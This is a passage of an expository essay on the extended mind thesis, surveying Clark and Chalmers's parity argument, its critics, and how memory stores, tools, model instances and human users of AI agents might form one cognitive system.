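# The Extended Mind Applied to AI: When Memory Stores, Tools, Other Instances and Human Users Form One System

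## The parity principle, the coupling conditions and the parts of an AI system

The extended mind thesis is the view, in the philosophy of mind, that a person's mind can include things outside the body, such as a notebook or a computer file. Its standard form comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which opens by asking where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Clark and Chalmers answer that this depends on what the things outside the body are doing, and that some of them do the same work as parts of the brain. Other people place the boundary at the skin and skull.

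Language models raise the question in two new cases. When a person drafts her letters, checks her sums and plans her week with a chatbot, she may be thinking with the help of a tool, or she and the chatbot may be thinking together as one system. When a language model keeps notes in a file and loads them at the start of its next job, the file may be something the agent consults or a part of the agent. The subject of extension, meaning the individual whose mind or processing supposedly extends, is a person in the first case and software in the second, and an argument that works for the person may fail for the software.

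Engineers have started to borrow from the extended mind thesis. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on language agents, applies it to an agent's memory store. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) take from it the idea that the line between agent and environment is a design choice, but decline to commit to its claims about what a mind is. The original argument, however, was about people. It had two steps with different conclusions, one about processes, such as working out whether a shape fits a gap, and the other about beliefs.

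### Rotating a shape

A person sits at a computer screen and has to judge whether geometric shapes will fit into sockets. Clark and Chalmers describe three versions of the task:

- She rotates each shape in her imagination.
- She can rotate it in her imagination or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, and the button is faster.
- Some time in the future, she has a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer did, and she chooses between the implant and her imagination.

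Rotating a shape with the implant seems to be thinking just as much as rotating it in the imagination does. But the implant does the same computation as the button. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and appealing to that assumes what is in dispute. So using the button should count as thinking too. For readers who are unsure about the implant, Clark adds a Martian born with the same machinery in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics. He thinks nobody would deny that the Martian rotates shapes mentally.

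The button exists in the video game Tetris, where shapes fall down the screen and the player has to turn them to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers take their timings from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Speed by itself proves little, since a faster tool can still be just a tool. Players' reasons for using the button are better evidence. They turn a shape to position it, but often also to find out whether it will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help with recognition or search. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, is a merely pragmatic action, because the person doing it just wants the hole filled.

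Cases like these led to the rule that later writers call the parity principle. If part of the world does a job during some task, and we would call that job cognitive without hesitation if it went on inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Applying the parity principle means ignoring where a process happens when deciding whether it is cognitive. Clark grants that the electronics behind a Tetris screen are nothing like brain tissue, and says the principle does not require similarity at that level. It does require a prior sense of which jobs are cognitive. Clark thinks we have one, a rough grasp of the part cognition plays in guiding intelligent behaviour, but he admits that he cannot argue much further with someone whose intuitions differ. This limits the principle's use in strange cases, where a reader's verdict will depend on the notion of cognition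 she already holds.

The principle rests on a claim about coupling, a two-way causal link in which a subject and an outside resource jointly govern behaviour. The Tetris player presses a button to turn the shape, the new image changes what she sees, and what she sees determines her next press. Without the button she would play worse, as she would if she lost part of her brain. Clark and Chalmers regard such a coupled system as a cognitive system in its own right. Whether coupling can make a thing part of the thinking, or only a cause of it, became the main dispute over the thesis. Clark and Chalmers call their position active externalism to distinguish it from the older externalism about meaning of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. On the older view, what a person means by "water" depends on the substance she has dealt with in the past, and two people with different pasts could mean different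 things while behaving identically. In the Tetris case, the outside part is active in the present, and a change in it changes what the player does.

One objection is that a Tetris player can walk away from the machine. Perhaps real cognition includes only what a thinker carries everywhere, which would exclude a calculator or a screen. "The Extended Mind" grants that this objection has some force, but argues that reliable coupling matters more than where the coupled thing is. Someone who always carries a calculator can rely on it about as well as on her brain, which also loses capacities during sleep or drunkenness. A process can also be cognitive when the link is temporary. If people could plug an extra short-term memory module into their brains, the processes that used it would be cognitive while it was plugged in.

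### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers concede that a person could accept everything they say about rotation and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences depend on the brain alone. Their next argument is therefore about standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them, such as a belief about an address.

Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was there even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. "The Extended Mind" argues that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the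 same role for him as Inga's memory did for her.

The most common response, according to Clark, is what he calls the Otto 2-step. On this view, Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and he formed a belief about the museum when he read it. But one could describe Inga in the same way: she wanted to go to the museum, she believed that her memory held the address, and her memory supplied it. Nobody explains Inga like that. She normally uses her memory without having any beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook with as little thought. Clark and Chalmers say that bringing the notebook into the explanation of everything he does would be "one step too many".

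The strength of this argument depends on how Otto uses his notebook. For a tourist who opens a guidebook once, the extra step in the explanation is informative, because she knew where to look but not where the museum was. Clark and Chalmers agree that a single consultation would hardly support a standing belief. The step is redundant only because Otto uses his notebook constantly and without reflection, so the argument needs an account of what counts as such use.

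Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. If the notebook entries are beliefs, then two people with the same brain believe different things, and that difference affects where they go. Putnam's and Burge's twins never differ in that way. A critic who rejected the original story can still say that the twins share all their beliefs and own different notebooks.

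Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, puts the reasoning into three lines:

1. What makes an object part of a mental state is the role it plays.
2. An object outside the body can play the same role as an object that plainly is part of an ordinary mental state.
3. Therefore an object outside the body can be part of a mental state.

This role is that of standing beliefs and unconscious processes. Clark and Chalmers leave conscious experience out of the thesis and allow that it may depend on the brain alone. Vold finds no good reason for this restriction. Anyone who rejects the second line of argument has to find a relevant difference between Otto and Inga that is more than her information being inside her head and his being outside.

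### Lost access, slow access and looking things up

Clark and Chalmers require the information to be easily available when the subject needs it. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he cannot read it in the shower or in the dark. But Inga's memory is also out of reach when she is asleep or drunk, and a surgeon could tamper with it. We do not say that her belief vanishes then. Clark and Chalmers do accept that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when it would have been useful.

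Otto's access is also slow. Clark and Chalmers compare him with Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy's recall is less efficient, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They would become reluctant to credit her with the belief if she had to struggle for the address with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help to recall it. They don't specify how slow access can be before it no longer supports a belief.

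A harder objection is that Otto has to look at a page, while Inga recalls without looking at anything. The reply is that calling Otto's reading perception assumes that the notebook lies outside the system, which is the point in dispute. If Otto and the notebook are one system, the information moves within it. Otto's retrieval still comes with a visual experience, but so does the Terminator's in the film of that name. What the machine recalls appears as a display in its field of view, and that hardly stops it from being memory. Clark later conceded that both sides are in danger of assuming their conclusions here. The philosopher Martin Davies had suggested to him that Otto could misread his notebook, which makes it look like part of the outside world. Clark answered that Inga can also make a mistake in retrieval, even when the trace in her brain is sound.

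### The four coupling conditions

Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's case that make the talk of belief fit so well:

- **Constancy.** Where the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Accessibility.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds there without scrutiny, as people usually accept their own memories.
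- **Past endorsement.** The information is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires past endorsement, though they have no such doubts about the other three features. Perhaps a person can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and she would then hold beliefs she never consciously accepted. A footnote adds that constancy and past endorsement both seem to make belief depend partly on history. A reader who dislikes this can drop past endorsement and treat constancy as a disposition, a matter of what the subject would do.

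Clark and Chalmers hold that the notion of belief applies less and less as a case loses these features, so the features are not a checklist. Some cases in between may have no definite answer. A pocket diary is close to Otto's notebook if its owner nearly always consults it, and further off if she often says "I don't know" without opening it. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail on several counts unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. They saw no reason in principle why another person could not play the notebook's part.

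A person's standing beliefs are part of who she is, so if some of Otto's are in the notebook, then Otto himself is a system made up of an organism and a notebook. This claim bears most directly on where an agent ends, and it rests on the argument about belief. The rotation argument does not support an equally strong claim about the Tetris player and her machine.

### A process may extend where a belief does not

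Clark and Chalmers use the four features to explain when someone can be said to have an extended belief. They do not require them of the rotate button in Tetris. A visitor who plays the game in an arcade for ten minutes and never comes back has no constant relation to the machine, and it holds no information that is there because she once accepted it. By the parity principle, the button may still be part of her thinking while she plays, and Clark adds the words "for that time" when he restates the principle. A belief, however, must persist when the person is not using it. Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while his notebook is shut. A process can therefore extend into a resource that holds none of the subject's beliefs. Clark treats the claim about belief as the stronger one because the stored information must also function like an ordinary belief, guiding reasoning and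 action in roughly the usual way once it is retrieved.

Later statements blur this distinction. *Memento's Revenge* replaces the four features with three conditions and drops past endorsement. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the subject must more or less automatically endorse what she gets from it, and the information must be easy to reach when she needs it. Clark now presents the conditions as a test for whether something belongs to a person's cognitive system, which covers more than belief. He judges that a neural implant and Otto's notebook pass, a book in one's home library fails, and other people pass only in rare cases. Google on a phone also fails, he says, because it does not meet the condition on automatic endorsement.

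Vold reads the conditions even more strictly, as each necessary and together sufficient for any resource, inside or outside the head, to be part of a mind. On that reading, failing one condition rules a resource out, whereas on the 1998 wording it only weakens the case for including it. The choice of reading matters a good deal when a resource is always at hand but its user checks what she gets from it.

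The trust condition can also lapse overnight. Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, objected that notebooks lie in a public space where other people can plant false information, so users need defences that the brain does not need against itself. Clark replied that if Otto notices tampering and starts to double-check his entries, the notebook stops being part of his cognitive system. The same seems to follow if his suspicion is mistaken. The less guarded a person is about a channel, the closer it comes to an internal one. Clark's test is how guarded people actually are, not how easily they could be deceived, because an alien able to meddle with synapses could deceive anybody.

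### One request through an AI agent

A current AI agent is a language model plus a harness, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The harness, or scaffold, is ordinary code that builds the model's input, carries out its tool requests and calls it again with the results.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say her kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund, and an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models handles the message. The outline of this case follows an example in *Memory tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The kettle, the help articles and the order lookup are invented.

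The model's weights are numbers that training fixed before the message arrived, and nothing in the request will change them. They hold the model's command of English and its general knowledge, including what a refund is, but nothing about this customer's order. Zhou and colleagues point out that a single set of weights has to serve millions of users. To correct even one fact in it, developers must retrain the model, edit the weights or patch the behaviour with further training, and each can have side effects on other abilities.

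The scaffold now combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message into one text. This text goes into the context window, which is the text a model can take into account when producing its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model. The model's own output counts towards the limit. The model can use only what is in its weights or in this window.

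By this point the scaffold may already have searched a collection of help articles for the passages closest to the message and pasted them into the prompt, before the model has produced anything. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and in this plain form the model does not choose what it gets. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a move towards retrieval during the run, where the model starts with only file paths or links and requests the contents as it needs them. This takes longer but keeps much irrelevant text out of the context window.

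The memory store in the example, which is used during the run, is a folder of files outside the weights that persists from one conversation to the next. The model's first output includes a short structured text naming the memory tool, the command "view" and the folder's path. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command and adds the resulting list to the context window, which shows one file of customer-service guidelines and one of refund policies. The model then outputs a request for the refund policies, and the scaffold copies those in as well. The path is only a label, which the developer's code can map to a directory or to entries in a database. The model looks in the folder first because, when a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's system automatically inserts an instruction to view the memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context window might be reset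 at any moment.

If the policy allows refunds within thirty days, the reply depends on the date of purchase. That date is in neither the weights nor the window, so the model outputs a request for the order-lookup tool. The scaffold queries the shop's database and adds the date to the window as text. A tool is any function that the scaffold will run on request. Some tools fetch information, and others act on the world, such as one that pays out the refund. The model then uses the date to write its reply to the customer. It may also output a request to save a note about the broken kettle in a new memory file, and the scaffold saves it.

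An instance, one running copy of the model with its own context, handled the message. If another customer writes in the same second, a different instance answers her, using the same weights but with other text in its window. An instance can also hand part of a job to another instance, called a sub-agent, that starts with a clean window. Anthropic's engineers report that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and often returns a summary of one or two thousand. A memory store can also serve more than one instance. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, some of them read-only, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from.

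The parts of an AI system are not paired one to one, as Otto and his notebook are. One set of weights runs in many instances, many instances can read one store, and the weights and the store remain when an instance ends. The subject in the museum story is clearly Otto, a man with a body and a failing memory, but in the shop's agent it could be the weights, a single instance, or an instance together with its scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues, in discussing the cognition of such agents, also have to ask whether to study the model, the whole system or the environment around it.

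## Whether coupling can make a thing part of a mind

The board and pieces are part of a chess game, while a pizza the players eat to keep going only helps them play. Philosophers call the first relation constitution and the second causal influence. Adams and Maher use this example in *Cognitive Spread* because they find the difference hard to define in general but easy to illustrate. Critics of the extended mind accept that Otto's notebook influences what he does but deny that it is part of his thinking, and most of their objections would apply to any outside resource.

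### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense. In the joke, Clark is asked why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and he answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. The coupling-constitution fallacy, as they call it, is to conclude that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is coupled to her. The neurons that lead into a muscle are coupled to it, but they are not part of the muscle. If constant availability, use and trust could make a notebook part of a person's memory, they could do the same for a rock.

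Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies with a joke of the same form. Why did the neuron in the monkey's visual cortex think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, but this one is part of a system that does. Clark concludes that Adams and Aizawa are wrong to ask whether a pencil or a notebook is itself cognitive. He and Chalmers proposed the coupling conditions to determine when an object is part of a larger system that thinks. He adds that his critics need coupling too, because even if some objects are suited by nature to be parts of minds, something still has to settle whose mind a given object belongs to.

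Adams and Maher (this is Zed Adams, not Fred) agree that the argument for the extended mind does not commit the fallacy. They set it out in four steps:

1. Something inside the head, Y, is part of a cognitive system Z.
2. Something outside the head, X, interacts with the rest of Z just as closely as Y does.
3. So X does the same job as Y.
4. So X is part of Z.

The argument concludes that the notebook and Otto's body belong to one system. The comparison with the muscle suggests that the notebook becomes part of his body, which nobody claims. Close interaction also requires more than causal contact. Adams and Maher take the idea from the philosopher John Haugeland, who compared it to how a university works. The members of a department deal with each other constantly and in detail, even when their offices are in different buildings, but they send the dean a short report. By this standard, the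 pencil in the joke is not coupled to the mathematician's thinking, because she had already done the sum in her head. But if she multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, the positions of the digits she has written help determine what she works out next.

So the charge of fallacy fails against the argument as a whole, but the third step still needs support. Coupling alone cannot supply it, as Adams and Maher show with the example of Nat, a bungee jumper. We have to mention the cord to explain how his body moves, and his body to explain how the cord moves. The two form a tightly coupled system, but none of Nat's thinking takes place in the cord.

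### Whether a part needs meaning of its own

Adams and Aizawa's remedy is a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that separates cognitive processes from all others. They admit that psychology has no settled account of it, but they propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process and involves non-derived content, which is meaning that does not come from convention. A stop sign means what it does because people agreed on it, but people can't decide what the firing of some group of neurons means, because nobody can pick out the neurons that carry a particular thought. Adams and Aizawa think that brain states get their meaning in some natural way, and that the ink in Otto's notebook does not.

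The condition is also a reason not to count the rotate button in Tetris as part of the player's mind. Adams and Aizawa say the shapes on the screen are the blocks the player has to rotate, not representations of blocks, so the shapes have no content at all.

In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa call their position contingent intracranialism. They allow that a mind could extend beyond the brain but deny that human minds currently do.

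Clark offers two counterexamples. In the first, a person solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets. The overlap stands for shared members only by convention, yet picturing it is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention governs circles on paper. They grant that nobody would have the mental image without the convention, just as nobody would picture cars if cars had never been invented, but they deny that the convention gives the image its meaning.

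In the second example, Martians are born with an organ that stores pictures of text they have seen, which they can call up and read later. Clark thinks we would count this organ as part of a Martian's memory even while it is idle, although it holds only conventional writing. He complains that Adams and Aizawa never responded to this example. It is the better of the two because the stored text is the same kind of thing as the text in Otto's notebook.

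Both examples illustrate that a requirement on a whole may not apply to each of its parts. Even if a mind must be conscious, it does not follow that each of its parts must be. Likewise, a mind may need some states with non-derived content without needing them everywhere. When Otto reads his notebook, the process includes plenty of such states in his brain. Adams and Aizawa would have to show that every part of a cognitive process must contain some non-derived content, and they give little reason to believe it. Clark has removed one reason for excluding the notebook, but has not shown that it is part of Otto's mind.

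### Otto corrects his notebook

Adams and Maher accept that minds need non-derived content, and ask what gives a system such content. They begin with another idea of Haugeland's. Write on a sheet of paper that all frogs eat insects and that Fido is a frog, and nothing happens. Put the same two sentences into someone's head as beliefs, and she will probably conclude that Fido eats insects. Thoughts interact in ways that fit their meanings. But so do the symbols in a calculator, which few people would credit with thoughts, so Adams and Maher add that the system must "give a damn" about getting things right. It must be able to criticise itself at three levels, and they illustrate each with Otto:

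- He goes to 11 East 53rd Street and finds no museum there. He telephones, learns that the address is 11 West 53rd Street, and corrects the entry.
- He notices that the notes he makes when drunk keep misleading him, and looks for a better rule about when or how to write things down.
- He develops a tremor that makes his writing illegible, and gives up the notebook altogether.

Nothing on Nat's cord represents anything, so he and the cord have nothing to correct. This distinguishes Nat's case from Otto's without appealing to what is inside the skull. One objection is that Otto does all the correcting, while the notebook is only written in. Adams and Maher reply that Inga's stored memory of the address does not correct anything either, and we count it as part of her mind because of what it does within the whole system.

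That reply is fair, but everything in the three stories also fits a man who takes good care of a tool. An editor who corrects an encyclopedia, revises her rules for checking it and finally abandons the project has gone through all three levels, yet we would not normally say that the encyclopedia was part of her mind. Self-criticism is a plausible test of whether a system thinks, but we can't use it to decide whether that system is Otto alone or Otto together with his notebook.

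A standing policy of suspicion towards half the pages in Otto's notebook is also hard to reconcile with the coupling conditions. Otto is supposed to accept his entries without scrutiny, and on Clark's view the notebook stops being part of his mind if he starts to double-check it. He can still correct a single entry after a failed trip, since Inga would revise her memory too.

### The embedded alternative

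A man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. His brain could maintain a detailed picture of the whole room and compare everything in it with a stored picture of her. Or he could look for signs of life and speak to whatever he finds. The second method takes much less computation because it relies on the fact that nobody else is in the room.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, uses this case to explain embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside the organism. Psychologists who accept this view will look for less machinery inside the head and more use of outside cues. They will still treat the man as the one who thinks, whereas the extended view would often require them to treat him and parts of his surroundings as a single unit.

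Rupert warns against sliding from the first view to the second. We may be unable to understand how someone thinks without studying her surroundings, but that does not make the surroundings part of her thinking. A historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand the German invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Since the embedded view requires less revision of existing theory, Rupert holds that we should prefer it unless the extended view explains something better. This puts a heavy burden of proof on Clark and Chalmers. An experiment in which people perform worse without their notebooks, for instance, would not meet it, because the embedded view predicts the same result.

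Rupert also argues that inner and outer memory differ too much for science to treat them as one kind, a conclusion Richard Menary quotes in his introduction to a 2010 collection on the extended mind. Human memory has features that a notebook lacks. People tend to recall the last items on a list better than those in the middle, they remember more when they can group items into chunks, and old material can interfere with new.

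### How closely the outside has to match the inside

Clark accepts the differences but denies that they matter. Suppose Otto sees a road accident and writes down the colour of the car in his notebook. If he had relied on his brain, an experimenter might later have planted a false memory of the colour, which can't be done to the notebook. But in either case the colour he retrieves, true or false, will guide his answers and further beliefs in the same way. Clark therefore requires only a rough similarity. The information must usually be trusted, and it must guide reasoning and choice enough like beliefs do that its owner could live among people without constant misunderstandings. Clark says that requiring an exact match would disqualify an alien whose recall was slightly slower than ours or less prone to damage.

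Adams and Aizawa find the coarse comparison useless for science. A camera, a DVD player and a piece of string process information differently from the brain and from each other, and people can make tools out of anything. A science of brains plus tools would therefore have to cover an unlimited range of mechanisms. Clark answers that the brain's own mechanisms may be nearly as varied. For example, conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand seem to rely on different computations. Adams and Aizawa can accept this, because an organ made of neurons still has a limited range of mechanisms. They also point out that Clark offers no psychological law that covers both brains and tools. Clark hopes for a few such laws but says a science of the mind would be possible without them.

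The philosopher Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that the coarse comparison is correct if functionalism is, and that this counts against functionalism. Functionalism is the theory that what makes something a mental state is the job it does, whatever it is made of. One of its attractions is that it allows for Martians who have minds but whose memories work differently from ours. To allow for them, we have to compare memories coarsely. But then we can imagine a Martian with almost any odd store in its head, including one that came with a great deal of information the Martian has never looked at. If we count that store as part of the Martian's mind, parity requires us to count an outside store that does the same job, so a person who walks into a library would believe what is in the books.

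The coupling conditions were supposed to prevent this. They exclude the library, because its visitor has not read the books and would not accept everything in them without scrutiny. Sprevak replies that the Martian's inner store need not meet those conditions either, so it is arbitrary to impose them only on things outside the head. A defender of the extended mind can still say that the unread store is not part of the Martian's mind until the Martian relies on it. That seems reasonable for beliefs, but it is less convincing for processes, since a person can have an inner ability she has never used.

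### Cognitive bloat and a smaller mind

Critics call this kind of result cognitive bloat, meaning that once the mind extends beyond the skull, it includes things that nobody wants to count as mental. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that Otto's notebook entries do the same job as Inga's standing beliefs. She avoids the bloat by denying that standing beliefs are part of the mind at all. On her view, only occurrent states, the thoughts and sensations a person is having now, are mental in the full sense. Stored information counts only derivatively, because it can become or shape such thoughts.

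Gertler's first argument is about explanation. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook affects what Otto does. Gertler replies that it does so only by changing what he thinks when he reads it. Twin Otto, whose notebook has 51st Street written in it, might misread his own handwriting as 53rd and walk the same way as Otto. Once we know what each of them is thinking, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of what they do. The same is true of Inga's memory trace, so Gertler excludes both from the mind.

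A defender might reply that stored beliefs sometimes cause behaviour directly. But suppose Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook, and the robot, acting on this information, knocks his knee so that his leg shoots out. On this view, Otto's beliefs would have caused the movement, so it would count as something he did.

She also imagines a woman, Elsa, who has handed control of her thoughts to a demon she believes is benevolent. The demon is always present and puts thoughts into her mind without delay, and she cannot help accepting them. Elsa and the demon therefore meet the coupling conditions, or come close, which would make the demon part of her mind. But when Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something like the demon.

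In a third case, Otto has a twin, Ingo, who has the same disease, and the two share one notebook and trust each other's entries completely. If the entries are beliefs, the brothers share the beliefs themselves, not just their content, and neither has special access to his own. Clark does not find this absurd. If scientists let someone else tap into a person's stored memories, he says, the memories would still belong to that person. He thinks it is only a fact about present human biology that each of us alone can reach our own memories.

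Gertler restricts the mind to conscious thought. Clark admits that any such view is consistent, but he objects that it shrinks the mind too far. Someone who is not thinking about her children, her politics or her native language would have none of them in her mind in the full sense, and little would remain to make her the person she is. Gertler and Clark agree that the notebook and the memory trace should be treated alike, but they disagree about whether the mind includes both or neither, and parity alone cannot settle that.

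### Parts that differ and work together

Menary and John Sutton hold that outside resources are valuable because they differ from the brain. This view, called complementarity, gives up the search for likeness between the two. A written list does not fade, and people can reorder it, copy it or hand it to someone else, while brain memory is good at other things. Menary and Sutton think scientists should study how the two work together on a task. Menary calls this cognitive integration.

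Rupert's observations about lists and chunks don't count against complementarity, which predicts such differences. Complementarity also fits long multiplication better than parity does. Few people could keep eight rows of digits in their heads, so it doesn't help much to ask whether we would call the process cognitive if it happened there.

Under the parity principle, the notebook counts as part of the mind because it does what an accepted part does. Without parity, an outside resource that does something no inner part does needs another reason to count. Its having different strengths from the brain isn't enough, because on the embedded view too, brains and tools combine their different strengths. Menary finds the reason in two-way influence. In his view, a diary that merely jogs someone's memory is a cause of her remembering, not part of it. But when she works with the diary, and what she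 does to it and what it shows her together determine her next move, he counts the whole process as remembering.

Rupert objects that such arrangements come and go. Psychologists want to explain how a two-year-old becomes a five-year-old, and for that they need an individual who persists. Menary compares the person to a spider, which catches prey with a web and keeps that ability even when it loses the web and has to rebuild it. Menary thereby answers the worry about change, but he also concedes something to Rupert, because the lasting ability seems to belong to the spider.

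### Acting on the part and on the whole

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between causes and constituents gives us anything to test. According to Menary, Susan Hurley complained that writers on the subject use it without explaining it, and Don Ross and James Ladyman argued that mature sciences such as physics and economics do without it. Others have looked for an experiment that would distinguish the two.

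The best-known proposal comes from the study of mechanisms in neuroscience. It is called mutual manipulability, and David Kaplan applied it to the boundary of the mind in 2012. Let X be the state of a suspected part and W the behaviour of the whole. The test has two conditions:

- P(W | do(X = x)) ≠ P(W) for some x. Setting the part to a new state changes how the whole behaves.
- P(X | do(W = w)) ≠ P(X) for some w. Setting the whole to a new behaviour changes the state of the part.

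P is probability, and "do" means that an experimenter causes the state instead of waiting for it to occur. Both conditions must hold.

In Otto's case, W is his recalling where the museum is, and X is the state of the notebook, including its entries and whether it is open. The notebook meets the first condition because if we change 53rd to 51st in it, Otto comes up with the wrong street. It meets the second because if we prompt him to recall the address by telling him about the exhibition, he takes out the notebook and opens it at the right page. The battery in his wall clock fails both conditions. The oxygen in his room meets the first, since he would recall nothing without it, but it fails or nearly fails the second, since recalling an address hardly changes the air. The test therefore helps separate active contributors from background conditions.

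The problem is with the second condition, which requires an intervention on the whole that reaches the part only by way of the whole. Speaking to Otto changed his brain, which moved his hand, which opened the notebook. That is an ordinary causal chain from one component to another rather than an intervention on his recalling as a whole, and someone who thinks the notebook is a mere tool would predict every link of it. No experiment could meet the condition, because a whole has no behaviour apart from what its parts do, so any intervention that changes the whole must change some of its parts at the same time.

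One repair is to ask whether the notebook lies on the causal path from the start of the task to its end, instead of talking about acting on the whole. The notebook does lie on that path, but so does the museum's receptionist if Otto phones to ask for the address. We could exclude her only if we already knew where Otto's thinking stops.

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short proposal without data, applies the mutual manipulability test to people who use language models. Researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and see whether the person reasons differently. They would also change the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs change. But the second experiment intervenes on one component, the person, rather than on the pair as a whole. Almost any chatbot would pass it, since its outputs depend on the prompts. Together,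 the two experiments can show that person and model influence each other, so the test does not distinguish constitution from strong two-way dependence.

### Feedback loops and degrees of integration

Orestis Palermos has argued that two-way influence is enough if it is continuous. His model is the feedback loop, and a standard example in this literature is the governor on a steam engine. Spinning weights control a valve, the valve controls the engine's speed, and the speed controls the weights. Because each continuously affects the others, we cannot separate their contributions and have to describe them as one system. Palermos holds that when a person and a device are linked in this way during a cognitive task, the system that carries out the task includes both. He thus answers the objection that coupling never amounts to constitution.

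The loop criterion handles cognitive bloat well. A phone book influences its reader, but the reader doesn't change the phone book, so the criterion leaves it outside the mind. But the criterion has trouble counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. When he looks up an address, information flows only from the page to his brain, and when the notebook is shut, no information flows either way. Tetris and long multiplication on paper fit the criterion better because the influence runs both ways. So loops can at most extend mental processes into the world, not standing beliefs.

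Even when the coupled things are processes, coupling alone does not show that they form one mind. Clark illustrates continuous mutual influence with a pair of dancers, each responding to the other at every moment. Explaining the dance requires studying both dancers together, yet they still have two minds. A loop shows that dependence runs both ways, but not whether it makes one thinker or links a thinker to something else. As in the case of Nat's bungee cord, a loop need not involve thinking at all.

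Richard Heersmink's approach is to measure integration without drawing a line. He describes a person's relation to a tool along eight dimensions:

- information flow, which can run one way, both ways, or continuously in a loop
- reliability, or how dependably she can get at the tool
- durability, or how long the relation lasts
- trust in the information
- procedural transparency, or how far she can use the tool without attending to it
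- informational transparency, or how easily she understands what it gives her
- individualisation, or how far the tool is fitted to her in particular
- transformation, or how far using it has changed her own abilities

Otto's notebook scores high on durability, trust and individualisation, and lower on information flow. A street map on a public sign scores low on nearly everything except, perhaps, trust. The coupling conditions are matters of degree here, which is close to how Clark and Chalmers first presented them.

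These dimensions describe a case in more detail than a yes or no, but they do not distinguish constitution from dependence. A violinist's relation to her violin is lasting, practised and highly individual, and it has transformed her. Someone who holds the embedded view can accept all of these scores and still maintain that her mind only depends on the violin. Reaching a verdict from the scale would require a threshold and a reason for putting it there. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* combines a high score with mutual manipulability, which is a stricter standard but does not justify the choice of threshold.

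### From modelling a person to being part of her

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes a test designed for AI. The claim is that a system which serves one person for long enough can pass from modelling how she thinks to being part of how she thinks. Zhao gives three criteria, in which H is the human, A is the AI and t is time:

- Bidirectional adaptation: I(Hₜ; Aₜ) > τ. The left side is mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one reveals about the state of the other, and τ is a threshold. The AI must have learned this user and not just the average one, she must have adapted to this system in particular, and each must keep adjusting to the other for a sustained period, which Zhao puts at six months or more.
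- Functional equivalence: φ(c, Aₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(c, H₀). Here φ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system carries out a cognitive function c, such as planning, H₀ is the person's own baseline, and δ is a tolerance. Judges should be unable to tell the AI's output from hers, the AI must cope with new situations about as well as she does, and its internal representations must reflect such things as which options she finds alike.
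- Causal coupling: P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁). Changing the state of the AI must change what she thinks next, and must do so in a way that is specific to her.

The third criterion has the same form as the first half of mutual manipulability. The second, more surprisingly, excludes Otto's notebook, the case that the extended mind thesis was built on, because the notebook cannot plan or draft anything. Zhao's five-level scale also puts notebooks at the bottom, as storage and mere tool use. The scale fits the criteria poorly, however. Zhao requires all three together, but lets a system become a component of the mind at the third level, which includes coding assistants, even though systems reach functional equivalence only at the fourth.

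Five predictions follow from the framework:

1. After long observation, an AI will predict a person's decisions about as well as she can herself. If people foresee their own next-day scheduling with 75% accuracy, and this varies by 8% between individuals, the AI must reach 69%.
2. Judges will be unable to tell messages that the AI writes from messages that people write.
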